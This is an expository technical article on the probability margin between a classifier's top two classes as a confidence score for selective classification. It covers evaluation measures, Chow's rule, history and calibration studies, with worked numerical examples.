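# The margin between the top two class probabilities as a confidence signal for deep classifiers

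## What the margin measures and how a warning score is judged

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog, fox and truck. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with weights tuned on labelled examples. The network gives every class a probability, and the classifier reports the class with the highest. Some of these answers are wrong, and the class name alone does not show which. Anyone who relies on a classifier, for instance in a hospital or a car, would like each answer to come with a second number that tends to be low when the answer is wrong.

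The probability margin, or gap, is the difference between the highest and second-highest class probabilities. It is an obvious candidate for a warning score. The classifier has already computed both probabilities, so finding the margin takes only a subtraction. A picture scored 48% cat and 45% dog also looks like a closer call than one scored 95% cat and 3% dog, and close calls should be wrong more often.

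### From raw scores to a margin

Suppose a classifier with four classes receives a photograph of a cat. Its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be positive or negative and don't have to sum to 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

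| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.702 |
| Dog | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.258 |
| Fox | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.035 |
| Truck | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| Sum | | 77.77 | 1.000 |

Cat has the highest probability and dog the second highest. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists the confidence scores that can be computed from such a row of logits. The most common is the top probability, here 0.702, known as the maximum softmax probability or MSP. Researchers use it as the standard baseline, partly because it would be the best possible score if the probabilities were exactly right (a result known as Chow's rule). The probability margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, 0.702 − 0.258 = 0.444. The logit margin is the same difference between the raw scores, 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0. Entropy uses all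 four probabilities. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed, which gives 0.74 here. It would be 0 if cat had all the probability and 1.39 if the four classes shared it equally, so high entropy means low confidence.

The two margins are easy to confuse. Dividing the cat probability by the dog probability gives 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1.0, the logit margin again. This always holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on ranking candidate diagnoses for rare diseases, relies on this cancellation because anything that raises or lowers all of a case's scores by the same amount drops out of the difference between the top two. The paper also cautions that the algebra doesn't establish whether the resulting number warns of errors, which has to be measured for classifiers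 too.

The sum does not cancel in the probability margin. If the fox and truck logits in the example both rise to 3.0, the logit margin stays at 1.0, but the top probability falls to 0.475, the runner-up to 0.175 and the probability margin to 0.300. In general, the probability margin equals the top probability multiplied by (1 − e^−d), where d is the logit margin, so it depends on both the gap between the top two classes and the share of probability that the other classes take. It also cannot exceed 1, so two answers with very different logit margins can have almost the same probability margin. With only two classes, logit margins of 10 and 20 correspond to probability margins of 0.9999 and, to eight decimal places, 1. An experiment that favours the logit margin is therefore not evidence for the probability margin, at least until someone has tested both.

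With two classes, all four scores rank images in the same order, so the choice of score affects only where to set the threshold. The rankings can differ when there are three or more classes.

All four scores are also computed from the logits alone, so two images with identical logits receive identical scores, however different the images are. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) calculate that, for one network whose last internal layer has 768 features, small changes along 767 of the 768 directions leave the top probability unchanged, to a first approximation. The same argument applies to the probability margin, which is also a single number computed from the logits.

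### The warning rule and the jobs it might do

To turn a score into a warning, the user picks a threshold. The system accepts an answer whose score reaches the threshold. Otherwise it flags the image and passes it to a person or a slower model, or falls back on a safe default. Researchers call this selective classification, and engineers call the check a runtime monitor when it runs beside a working system.

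A warning can serve several purposes, which the literature often conflates. One, the subject of most of this section, is to catch wrong answers on familiar inputs, such as when a classifier answers "dog" for a cat much like those in its training data. Another is to detect inputs that belong to no known class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, already treated these as separate problems with separate tests, and one of their results shows why. When they gave pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

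Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog happens to match the features that separate trucks from cars. The wide margin then shows only that the network rates truck far more probable than car, which doesn't help identify the dog as foreign. Training that improves the detection of foreign inputs can also worsen the detection of misclassifications. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network twice on 100 kinds of everyday object, once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix version was slightly more accurate and better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign, but its top probability was worse at separating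 its right answers from its wrong ones.

The remaining job is calibration, which means stating correct probabilities, so that 80% of all answers given at 80% are right. This is separate from warning of errors. A classifier that is right on 70% of images and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless as a warning because it never varies. Halving every score would make the scores wrong as probabilities but keep the images in the same order, so the warnings would not change. For this reason, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) recommend treating ranking and calibration as two tasks in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Not everyone has followed this recommendation. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts four research fields that study failure detection, each with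 its own measures and baselines.

### Ten images by hand

The table below lists ten invented images from a three-class problem, ordered by probability margin. The classifier gets seven right and three wrong. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the system accepts that image and every image above it.

| Image | Top probability | Second | Margin | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
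|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.85 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| G | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.36 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 |
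| H | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | right | 80% | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| I | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | wrong | 90% | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| J | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 0.300 |

Coverage is the share of images whose answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.30, the system accepts A to G, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is one in seven. It flags H, I and J, of which two are wrong and one is a false alarm. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but here a threshold of 0.80 raises it to one in three, because the confident mistake C is one of only three accepted answers. On real data with thousands of images, the curve of risk against coverage is smoother. Geifman and colleagues plotted this curve for a network on the CIFAR-100 collection, which has 100 classes, using the top probability as the score. The error rate was about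 29% with every answer accepted and about 6% with the less confident half rejected.

AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. In its discrete form, it is the average of the ten risks in the last column, which is 0.174 here. Lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random. If the three errors were at the bottom of the table, the average would be 0.065, the best any score could achieve with this classifier. A score that ordered the images at random would average 0.300.

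The figure depends on small conventions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range, which would give 0.177 here. When several images share a score, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, averages over their possible orders so that the result does not depend on how the file lists them.

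AUROC is a simpler measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table holds 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Only A and B outrank the mistake C, but all seven right answers outrank both I and J, so the right answer scores higher in 2 + 7 + 7 = 16 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 16/21, or 0.762. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

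The top probability does slightly worse on these images. It ranks I (0.55) above H (0.50), while the margin ranks H above I because the top two probabilities for I are so close. This swap lowers AUROC to 0.714 and raises AURC to 0.187. If the answer on H had been wrong and the answer on I right, the top probability would have done better than the margin, so the example shows only how the two scores can rank images differently.

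Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 for the top probability on handwritten digits and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. On the digits, the top probability averaged 86% across the wrong answers, which made it a very poor estimate of their chance of being right, but right answers still scored higher than wrong ones almost every time. Gogulapati's classifier for ten kinds of object gave an AUROC of 0.9230 with the top probability and 0.9233 with entropy. A difference of 0.0003 from a single training run is no reason to prefer one score over the other.

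One weakness of AURC, as Shin and Kim point out, is that it mixes the quality of the score with the accuracy of the classifier, so a network that makes fewer errors gets a lower AURC even if its warnings are no better. Geifman and colleagues introduced a common remedy, which is to subtract the best achievable value. This gives the margin in the table an excess AURC of 0.174 − 0.065 = 0.109. Cattelan and Silva also rescale the result so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, which makes it 0.46. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. This dispute matters for comparisons between two classifiers, but not for comparisons between the margin and the top probability on the same classifier, where accuracy is equal.

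The other weakness, that a few confident errors can dominate AURC, remains even then. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for each error's contribution to AURC. In the table, the confident mistake C contributes 0.143 of the 0.174, I contributes 0.021 and J contributes 0.010. Moving an error from second place to first would add 0.100, while moving one from last place to ninth would add only 0.011. Traub and colleagues built a toy case with 20 predictions in which one score beat another on AURC despite lower accuracy and lower AUROC. They found the same thing on real images, where a few confident errors changed the result of the comparison and several of the images responsible were ambiguous or mislabeled.

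Their replacement, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all images instead of only accepted ones, so an error's weight grows evenly with its rank. For the table, AUGRC is 0.095. Switching to AUGRC changed which of thirteen methods ranked in the top three on five of six datasets. AUROC avoids the overweighting but ignores accuracy, so a classifier that is usually wrong can score well on it. A careful comparison reports both kinds of measure, and preferably also the error rate at a coverage that someone would use.

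### The zip-code reader of 1989

Classifiers were rejecting close calls before softmax took on its current role. In the late 1980s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was building a reader for handwritten zip codes, using digits from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, explained in 1988 why rejecting some digits made economic sense. When a digit is rejected, the post office has to pay to find the destination by other means, but a misread digit costs more because it sends the envelope to the wrong place. To decide which digits to reject, the network compared its most active output with the runner-up. It misread about 6% of digits when it accepted all of them, and 1% of the remaining digits when it rejected 14%.

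In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) replaced much of the hand-built image processing with learning and stated their rule for accepting a digit. The highest output had to exceed one threshold, the second-highest had to stay below another, and the difference between them had to exceed a third. The test set held 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. Without rejection, the error rate was 3.4%, and all the errors were on handwritten digits. Reducing the error rate to 1% required rejecting 5.7% of all the test digits, or 9% when the test covered only handwritten ones.

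Those figures also give a rough count of the false alarms. An error rate of 3.4% on 2,707 digits is about 92 mistakes. Rejecting 5.7% removes about 154 digits, and a 1% error rate among the rest leaves about 26 mistakes, so the network had misread about 66 of the 154 rejected digits. Roughly three in five warnings were therefore for correct answers, a rate the post office could reasonably accept.

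Cattelan and Silva describe this as apparently the earliest practical use of the logit margin for selective classification. That description is only loosely accurate, because LeCun and colleagues trained each output towards +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, with no softmax and no requirement that the outputs sum to one, so the difference was not a probability margin. The difference was also only one of three conditions, and they do not report how well it would have worked alone.

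The rejection rates also look better than they should because, as LeCun and colleagues disclosed, they chose the three thresholds by measuring performance on the test set. In the table of ten images, anyone who can see the answers will put the threshold at 0.20, between the last right answer (H, at 0.25) and the first wrong one below it (I, at 0.15). Both flagged images are then mistakes, so the rule raises no false alarms. But 0.20 works this well only because of where these ten images happened to fall, and the next ten may well include a wrong answer at 0.30, which the rule would miss.

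Adjusting three thresholds gives more room to fit such accidents, and the published 5.7% came from the best setting found. On new mail, the same thresholds would probably have let through more than 1% errors, and the post office would have had to reject more digits to keep the rate at 1%. The paper doesn't give enough information to estimate how many more. The figure is also less reliable because about a quarter of the recorded errors came from wrong labels in the test data.

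Choosing thresholds on labelled images used in neither training nor the final test avoids this problem. Two members of the group, Denker and leCun, soon used such a third set for a related purpose. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1990), they observed that the outputs of a typical classification network are not probabilities, since they need not be positive or sum to one. They therefore used the extra images, which they called a calibration set, to estimate the probability of each digit, including the runner-up, from a given pattern of outputs.

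## Mathematical arguments: what a small margin implies when the probabilities are right

Suppose a classifier's probabilities are exactly right. If it scores a blurred photograph 70% cat and 26% dog, then 70% of photographs like that one show a cat and 26% show a dog. No trained network meets this assumption, but it is useful because any fault the margin has under it must come from the margin itself and not from bad probabilities.

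### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for deciding which answers to reject. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, restate his rule, which is to accept an answer if the top probability is at least some threshold T and reject it otherwise. When the probabilities are right and the classifier picks the most probable class, the top probability is the chance that the pick is correct, and one minus that probability is the chance of an error. The runner-up's probability does not matter separately, because a wrong answer counts as one error whichever other class is the true one.

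Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. Accepting an answer with top probability p₁ has an expected loss of 1 − p₁, so accepting is better than rejecting whenever p₁ is above 1 − c. If the loss from passing an image to a person is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, the threshold is 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same rejection loss to point out that the rule doesn't require full knowledge of the probabilities. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, the rule accepts an answer whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

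Many users cannot quantify how bad a rejection is but know what share of images they can have checked. The top probability is still the best score for them. Suppose a rule accepts an image with a top probability of 0.6 and rejects one with 0.7. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.1. The same kind of swap improves any rule that accepts an image with a lower top probability than one it rejects.

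*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves more generally that the same ordering of inputs is best whether the user sets a penalty for rejection, caps the selective risk and maximizes coverage, or fixes the coverage and minimizes the risk. The proof also covers classifiers that don't always pick the most probable class, provided the score reflects the chance that the chosen class is wrong. Any other score that puts the inputs in the same order does equally well, so the margin is as good as the top probability whenever the two put the inputs in the same order.

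With two classes, the top probability and the margin always rank inputs by confidence in the same order, because the runner-up's probability p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the margin is therefore 2p₁ − 1. A threshold of 0.80 on the top probability corresponds to a threshold of 0.60 on the margin.

### What the margin guarantees with more classes

With three or more classes, the margin determines only a range for the chance of an error, not its exact value. We write m for the margin and K for the number of classes.

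The chance of error is 1 − p₁, the total probability of the K − 1 classes other than the top one. The runner-up contributes p₁ − m to that total, so 1 − p₁ ≥ p₁ − m, which rearranges to 1 − p₁ ≥ (1 − m)/2. None of the K − 1 classes is more probable than the runner-up, so 1 − p₁ ≤ (K − 1)(p₁ − m), which rearranges to 1 − p₁ ≤ (K − 1)(1 − m)/K.

| Number of classes | Chance of error at m = 0.1 | At m = 0.5 | At m = 0.9 |
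|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% to 60% | 25% to 33% | 5% to 6.7% |
| 10 | 45% to 81% | 25% to 45% | 5% to 9% |
| 1,000 | 45% to 89.9% | 25% to 49.95% | 5% to 9.99% |

Both ends of each range can occur. With ten classes and a margin of 0.1, the chance of error is 45% if the top two classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 81% if the top class has 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each.

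When the probabilities are right, a small margin therefore always means a high chance of error, and a large margin means a low one. At a margin of 0.1, the answer is at most 55% likely to be correct, and it may be far less likely. At 0.9, the chance of error is below 10% however many classes there are. For any margin below 1, the upper limit on the chance of error is less than twice the lower limit, which also restricts how badly the margin can misorder two images. If one image's margin is at least twice as far from 1 as another's, as with margins of 0.8 and 0.9, the image with the smaller margin is certainly more likely to be misclassified.

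The limits also show when the margin alone is enough to apply Chow's rule. Suppose there are ten classes and one error is as bad as five rejections. Rejecting an image is correct if its margin is below 0.60, because its chance of being misclassified is then more than 20%, and accepting it is correct if its margin is above 0.78, because that chance is then less than 20%. Between 0.60 and 0.78, the user also needs the top probability, which the classifier has already computed.

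The logit margin gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the top class is 19 times as probable as the runner-up, which is a logit margin of about 2.9. With two classes, the chance of error is 5%. With ten it can be as high as 32%, and with 1,000 it can reach 98%, because the other 998 classes may each be as probable as the runner-up. In that last case the top class has a probability of 0.019 and the probability margin is 0.018, which is small enough to show that an error is likely, while the logit margin is still 2.9, the same as with two classes.

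### Two images in opposite orders

Kuboyama (2026) gives a small example of the disagreement in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* before comparing scores on trained image classifiers. Two images, P and Q, have the following probabilities over three classes.

| | Image P | Image Q |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 |
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.55 |
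| Probability margin | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Chance of error | 40% | 45% |

The top probability and entropy both rank P higher, while both margins rank Q higher. If the system can accept only one of the two images, selecting by margin means accepting Q, which has a 45% chance of error, instead of P, which has a 40% chance. Across 100 such pairs, this leads to five extra mistakes on average.

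The reversal comes from the classes below the runner-up. Let r be their total probability. Then p₂ = 1 − p₁ − r, and the margin equals 2p₁ − 1 + r, which is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 for P and 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32 for Q. The value of 2p₁ − 1 alone ranks the images correctly, but adding r reverses their order. If two images have the same top probability, they have the same chance of error, but the margin is larger for the one with the larger r. This effect is small when the classifier is confident, because r cannot exceed 1 − p₁. With a top probability of 0.99, the margin must lie between 0.98 and 0.99.

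So the margin is an imperfect measure of the chance of error, but it exactly measures the accuracy lost by switching to the runner-up. On images like P, always giving the second-best answer would lower accuracy from 60% to 39%, a loss of 21 points. On images like Q, it would lower accuracy from 55% to 23%, a loss of 32 points. The margin is therefore the right measure of how strongly the classifier favors its answer over the next one. The warning problem is different because the alternative to accepting an answer is usually to have a person check it, not to switch to the runner-up.

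The distinction matters most for small margins, which can come from a near-tie between two classes or from probability spread almost evenly over all of them. Suppose two more images in a ten-class problem both have a margin of 0.01. In the first, cat has 0.49, dog has 0.48 and the other eight classes share 0.03. In the second, cat has 0.109 and each of the other nine classes has 0.099. The chance of error is 51% for the first image and 89% for the second.

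The two cases also call for different responses. In the two-way tie, the true class is cat or dog 97% of the time, so a person or a second model only needs to choose between those two, and a system allowed to report both will nearly always include the right one. In the ten-way spread, the top two classes cover only 21% of the probability, so the classifier has hardly narrowed down the answer. The top probability (0.49 against 0.109) and the entropy (0.87 against 2.30) distinguish the two cases, but the margin does not.

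### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far we have treated all errors as equally bad, but on a road they seldom are. Suppose a car's vision system gives a patch of the image ahead a probability of 0.85 for road, 0.10 for pedestrian and 0.05 for other things. The top probability and the margin of 0.75 are both high enough for the answer "road" to pass most thresholds, despite an alarming one in ten chance of a pedestrian.

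The expected-cost rule takes this into account. An answer's expected cost is the cost of giving it when the true class is k, multiplied by the probability of k and summed over all classes. The system should give the answer with the lowest expected cost, or raise a warning if that costs less. The table uses invented costs: 100 for mistaking a pedestrian for road, 1 for any other confusion, and 0.5 for a warning that slows the car while another sensor checks.

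| Action | Pedestrian (0.10) | Road (0.85) | Other (0.05) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "road" | 100 | 0 | 1 | 10.05 |
| Answer "pedestrian" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Warn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The warning has the lowest expected loss despite the wide margin. If the monitor runs beside the classifier and cannot change its answer, the warning only has to be compared with the answer "road", and it is worth raising whenever its loss is below 10.05.

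If building and pedestrian swap probabilities, so that building has 0.10 and pedestrian has 0, the expected cost of "road" drops to 0.15 and the warning is no longer worthwhile. The margin is still 0.75, and the top probability and entropy are also unchanged, because all three scores depend only on the list of probabilities and not on which class each one belongs to. A monitor meant to protect pedestrians therefore needs the pedestrian probability. With these costs, it should flag the answer "road" once that probability exceeds about 0.5%.

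If every confusion has a loss of 1, the expected loss of an answer is 1 minus its probability, and the rule becomes Chow's rule again. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that choosing the most probable class therefore treats overlooking a person as no worse than braking unnecessarily.

Chan and colleagues tested how much the choice of costs matters on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. They kept the network's probabilities fixed and changed only the costs. In the part of the image where road usually appears, equal costs gave a recall of 95.0% for people, meaning that the system correctly labelled 95.0% of the true "person" area. Costs that favoured people outside the car raised recall to 99.8%, but the share of the area labelled "person" that really showed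 a person fell from 89.9% to 41.1%. Costs that favoured the passengers lowered recall to 70.1%. The costs were picked ad hoc, so these results are not evidence for any particular setting. They do show that costs, which a margin threshold cannot take into account, can matter as much as the probabilities.

### The likelihood-ratio account

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat each decision to accept an answer as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the answer is right and that it is wrong. This gives another way to derive the top probability as a confidence score, and it also explains when the logit margin should do well.

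Suppose blurred night scenes make up 2% of the images a classifier gets right and 8% of those it gets wrong. The likelihood ratio for such a scene is 2/8, or 0.25. If the classifier is right on 90% of all images, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 before we know the type of scene. Multiplying by 0.25 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance of being right. Suppose also that sharp daylight scenes make up 10% of the images it gets right and 2% of those it gets wrong. The ratio is then 5, so the odds are 45 to 1 and the chance of being right is 98%.

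The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that the best test accepts every input with a high enough likelihood ratio. Among all rules that falsely flag the same share of right answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong answers. The overall odds of 9 to 1 are the same for every image, so a higher ratio always means a higher chance of being right. If the top probability equals that chance for every input, ranking by it gives the same order as ranking by the likelihood ratio and is therefore optimal. This is Chow's conclusion, stated in terms of false alarms and missed errors.

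Heng and Soh start from the ratio of the top two probabilities, whose logarithm is the logit margin. In the notation above, p₁/p₂ equals the odds of a right answer, p₁/(1 − p₁), multiplied by 1 + r/p₂. With two classes, r is zero, so the factor 1 + r/p₂ is 1 and the logit margin is optimal. With more classes, the factor varies from image to image. For Kuboyama's image P it is 1.03, which turns odds of 1.50 into a ratio of 1.54. For Q it is 1.96, which turns odds of 1.22 into a ratio of 2.39, so the logit margin ranks Q above P even though Q is less likely to be classified correctly.

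Heng and Soh therefore add to their theorem the condition that the classes below the runner-up have far less probability than the runner-up. They support it by pointing to networks whose top five classes nearly always include the right one. This is rather weak support, because a network can put the right class in its top five almost every time and still divide the probability left over from the top two evenly among third, fourth and fifth place. In the proof, they claim only approximate optimality for more than two classes, and they offer their assumptions as a way to understand the scores, not as conditions that a network must meet.

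The condition also does not become easier to satisfy as the classifier grows more confident. In a ten-class problem with a top probability of 0.99, the logit margin is 4.6 if the runner-up has all of the remaining 0.01, and 6.8 if the other nine classes share it equally. The answer has a 1% chance of being wrong in both cases, and the probability margins are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.989. The theorem does not cover the probability margin, but the formula 2p₁ − 1 + r shows that this margin is also exactly optimal when r is zero, and that it departs less from the right order than the logit margin can.

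In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) use a toy problem in which the true probabilities are known. Points in a plane come from four equally common round clouds, one for each class, and the best classifier divides the plane into quadrants. They multiplied this classifier's logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. This never changes the chosen class, but it changed the curve of risk against coverage for the top probability. The curve for the logit margin cannot change, because multiplying every margin by the same positive factor preserves their order. They prove that the top probability's ranking approaches the logit margin's ranking as the multiplier grows.

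In this test the logit margin did better than the top probability. This does not contradict Chow's result, which assumes the probabilities are correct. The clouds have a variance of 0.15, so softmax gives the true probabilities only when the multiplier is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. All four multipliers in the experiment made the probabilities too flat.

At the correct multiplier, ranking by logit margin can also put points in the wrong order. A point at (0.106, 1.06) is close to one boundary and far from the other. Its top probability is 0.73 and its logit margin is 1.0. A point at (0.127, 0.127) is slightly farther from the nearest boundary but close to both, so three other classes have appreciable probability. Its top probability is 0.59 and its logit margin is 1.2. Ranking by logit margin accepts the second point first, although it is much more likely to be misclassified. The probability margins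 are 0.46 and 0.41, which put these two points in the correct order.

Liang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the logit margin rejects points near a boundary, since a small change in the inputs can push such points across it. This argument concerns shifted inputs, which Chow's rule does not address. Being unaffected by the scale of the logits is also not enough to make a score good. In a test on rare diseases, *One Score, Two Decisions* compared the margin between raw scores with the top score minus the average of all candidates' scores (the centred top score). Neither measure changes when all the candidates' scores shift by the same amount. When the system accepted the most confident 10% of cases, accuracy was 81.0% with the margin and 47.9% with the centred top score.

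The logit margin does have one practical advantage over the probability margin: it survives rounding. The same paper examines LIRICAL, a program that reports one ranking of candidate diseases both as likelihood ratios and as probabilities. On the probability scale, the leading disease was at the very top of the range in 79.8% of cases, and the difference between the top two was numerically zero in 28.0%. The margin was slightly better than the top score on the likelihood-ratio scale and clearly worse on the probability scale, although the diseases were in the same order on both.

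### From true probabilities to a network's estimates

Chow's rule loses its guarantee when the probabilities are wrong, and a real network only estimates them. Fumera and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that overlap in a region where the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. With a single threshold T, the classifier accepts doubtful answers for the overestimated class and rejects sound ones for the underestimated class. No value of T fixes both faults, but a higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the underestimated class can.

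Fumera and colleagues sorted 5,820 pixels of English farmland into five kinds of ground cover. They report that separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they chose the thresholds on the test pixels. Separate thresholds can all be set equal, which is the same as using a single one, so the best separate thresholds can never do worse on the data used to choose them.

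Chow's rule also assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that when some inputs may not, the best rule weighs both the top probability and how common such an input is among images from the listed classes compared with other images. This relative frequency cannot be computed from the class probabilities, so neither the top probability nor the margin can supply it.

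*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that earlier theory describes what an optimal selective classifier looks like but does not focus on how to build one. The claim that the top probability is optimal rests on a very strong assumption, that the model gives the right chance of error on each input. A calibration test cannot confirm this, because it checks only averages over many inputs and most photographs occur only once.

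The margin can therefore add information that the top probability lacks. For example, a network might give half of its images the probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and be right on 50% of them, and give the other half 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and be right on 70%. Its top probability is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is the same for every image and so cannot rank them. The margin is 0.21 for the first half and 0.40 for the second, and accepting only the images with the wider margin cuts the error rate from 40% to 30%. If the two accuracies were swapped, the same rule would select the less accurate half.

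Nobody can tell which of these networks they have from its outputs alone. *One Score, Two Decisions* proves this for raw scores with an example in which the top score and its lead over the runner-up are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In the first case, an answer is right exactly when the lead exceeds one half. In the second, it is right exactly when the top score exceeds one half. Both cases have the same distribution of scores and 50% accuracy. If the system accepts the half of its answers with the largest margins, all of the accepted answers are right in the first case, but only half are right in the second. Selecting by top score reverses these results. Finding out whether switching to the margin would help therefore requires labeled images or some other information beyond the scores.

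## Calibration measurements: what happens to the margin when the probabilities are wrong

Labelled images can also show how far a network's probabilities are from its accuracy. The usual method is to group answers with similar top probabilities and compare each group's average top probability with its share of correct answers. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented images.

| Top probability | Images | Average top probability | Share right | Difference | Size of difference × share of images |
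|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.62 | +0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.070 |
| Sum | 1,000 | | | | 0.092 |

The sum of the last column, 0.092, is the expected calibration error (ECE). The classifier is overconfident in the two upper groups and underconfident in the lowest. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so overconfidence in one group does not cancel underconfidence in another.

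Errors can still cancel within a group. Suppose half the answers in a group have a top probability of 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have a top probability of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time. The group's average top probability and its accuracy are both 0.90, so it adds nothing to ECE, even though the score ranks the two halves in the wrong order. Narrower groups would expose the problem, but each would hold fewer images and give a noisier estimate.

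### From overconfidence to underconfidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurements. It compares LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average top probability was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its top probabilities were far too high, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165. Most of the networks tested on images and text had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

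Temperature scaling corrects miscalibrated probabilities by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature, before softmax. The temperature was chosen to give the correct classes in a held-out labelled set the highest probabilities overall. This correction cut the ResNet's ECE to 0.013. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead raised the ECE to 0.255, because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

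We can no longer assume that deep classifiers are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly, compared with 81.8% for an older Vision Transformer, but its ECE was more than twice as high.

| Study | Network | Images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
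|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |

The two studies formed their groups differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The sixfold improvement for ConvNeXt is large enough to matter, and it shows that most of the error was in scale.

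A network's architecture does not determine whether it is overconfident or underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of these networks on four kinds of medical image, the convolutional ones (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers, whether old or new. On artificially corrupted skin images, calibration error rose with classification error for every network, which had not happened with the newer designs on ImageNet. They infer that the ImageNet behaviour came from training, especially on very large amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture.

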